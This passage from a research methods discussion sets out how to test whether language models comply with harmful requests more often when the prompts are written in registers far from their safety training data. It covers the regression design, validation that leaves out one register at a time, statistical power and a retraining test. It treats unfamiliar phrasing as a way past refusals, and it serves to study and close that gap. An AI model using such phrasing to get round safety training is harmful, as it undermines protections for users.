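Under the distance hypothesis, β₁ is positive. If β₁ were 0.5 and *D* were measured in standard deviations, each extra standard deviation would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which would raise a 20% rate of harmful answers to 29%.

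The regression also tests relative distance. Subtracting one distance from the other assumes that they have equal and opposite effects, which means β₂ = −β₁ when both are on the same scale. If β₂ were about zero, distance from the safety data would be enough to predict the failures. If β₁ were about zero and β₂ negative, familiarity with ordinary instructions would explain the failures, and the original hypothesis would be wrong.

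These effects will be hard to separate if registers far from the safety data are usually far from the instruction data too. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two distances, the standard error of each effect would be about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. The researchers should therefore look for registers that are close to one dataset and far from the other. They also need to vary the implied task separately from distance, for example by giving some prompts in each register a stated purpose and others none.

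A second regression with the same terms would predict refusals of the harmless look-alikes, to check whether distance just makes the model refuse less often overall.

#### Predicting new registers

A regression with this many terms can fit a lot of noise, so a good fit to known results isn't enough. The researchers should leave out each register in turn, fit the regression to the others, and predict the harmful compliance rate in the missing one. They should leave out closely related registers together, such as news reports and newspaper editorials.

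Leaving out random prompts instead would make the test far too easy, because the regression would be fitted to other prompts in the same register and could learn that register's failure rate without using distance.

The predictions should beat several simple alternatives:

- the model's average rate in the other registers
- prompt length alone
- comprehension alone
- the model's rate in whichever other register has the most similar grammar

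Always predicting a model's average refusal rate is a stronger baseline than it looks. If the model's rates in different registers are typically within 5 points of its average, this prediction will typically be off by no more than 5 points. Distance from training data is useful only if it gives clearly more accurate predictions.

#### Why the number of registers matters most

Distance varies between registers, so the effective sample size is the number of registers, not the number of prompts. Ten thousand prompts in eight registers would give a very precise failure rate for each register, but only eight points on a graph of failure rate against distance.

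With eight registers, the rank correlation (ρ) between distance and harmful compliance must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and one misplaced register can decide whether it does. For *n* = 8, ρ is 1 − Σ*d*²/84, so the squared differences in rank can total at most 22. If the two rankings agree except that one register is four places too high, four others each move down by one, and Σ*d*² is 16 + 4 = 20, which is just significant. If that register is five places too high, Σ*d*² is 25 + 5 = 30 and ρ is 0.64, which is not significant.

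| Number of registers | Rank correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with eight registers would detect it about one time in four, and a study with 30 about four times in five. The eight grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues studied would therefore be too few for a convincing test, even if someone measured the forms' distances from the training data. Adding models helps less than adding registers, because models often fail on the same wordings. All 16 models in that study, for instance, failed most often on conditionals.

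The last step would be to retrain a model, adding the same number of safety examples in each of several registers where the regression predicts many failures and several where it predicts few. If distance causes the failures, the distant registers should improve more. Registers with few failures have less room to improve, so the researchers should also compare pairs of near and distant registers that started with similar failure rates. If the near ones improved just as much, the extra examples would be helping for some reason other than closing a gap in the data.
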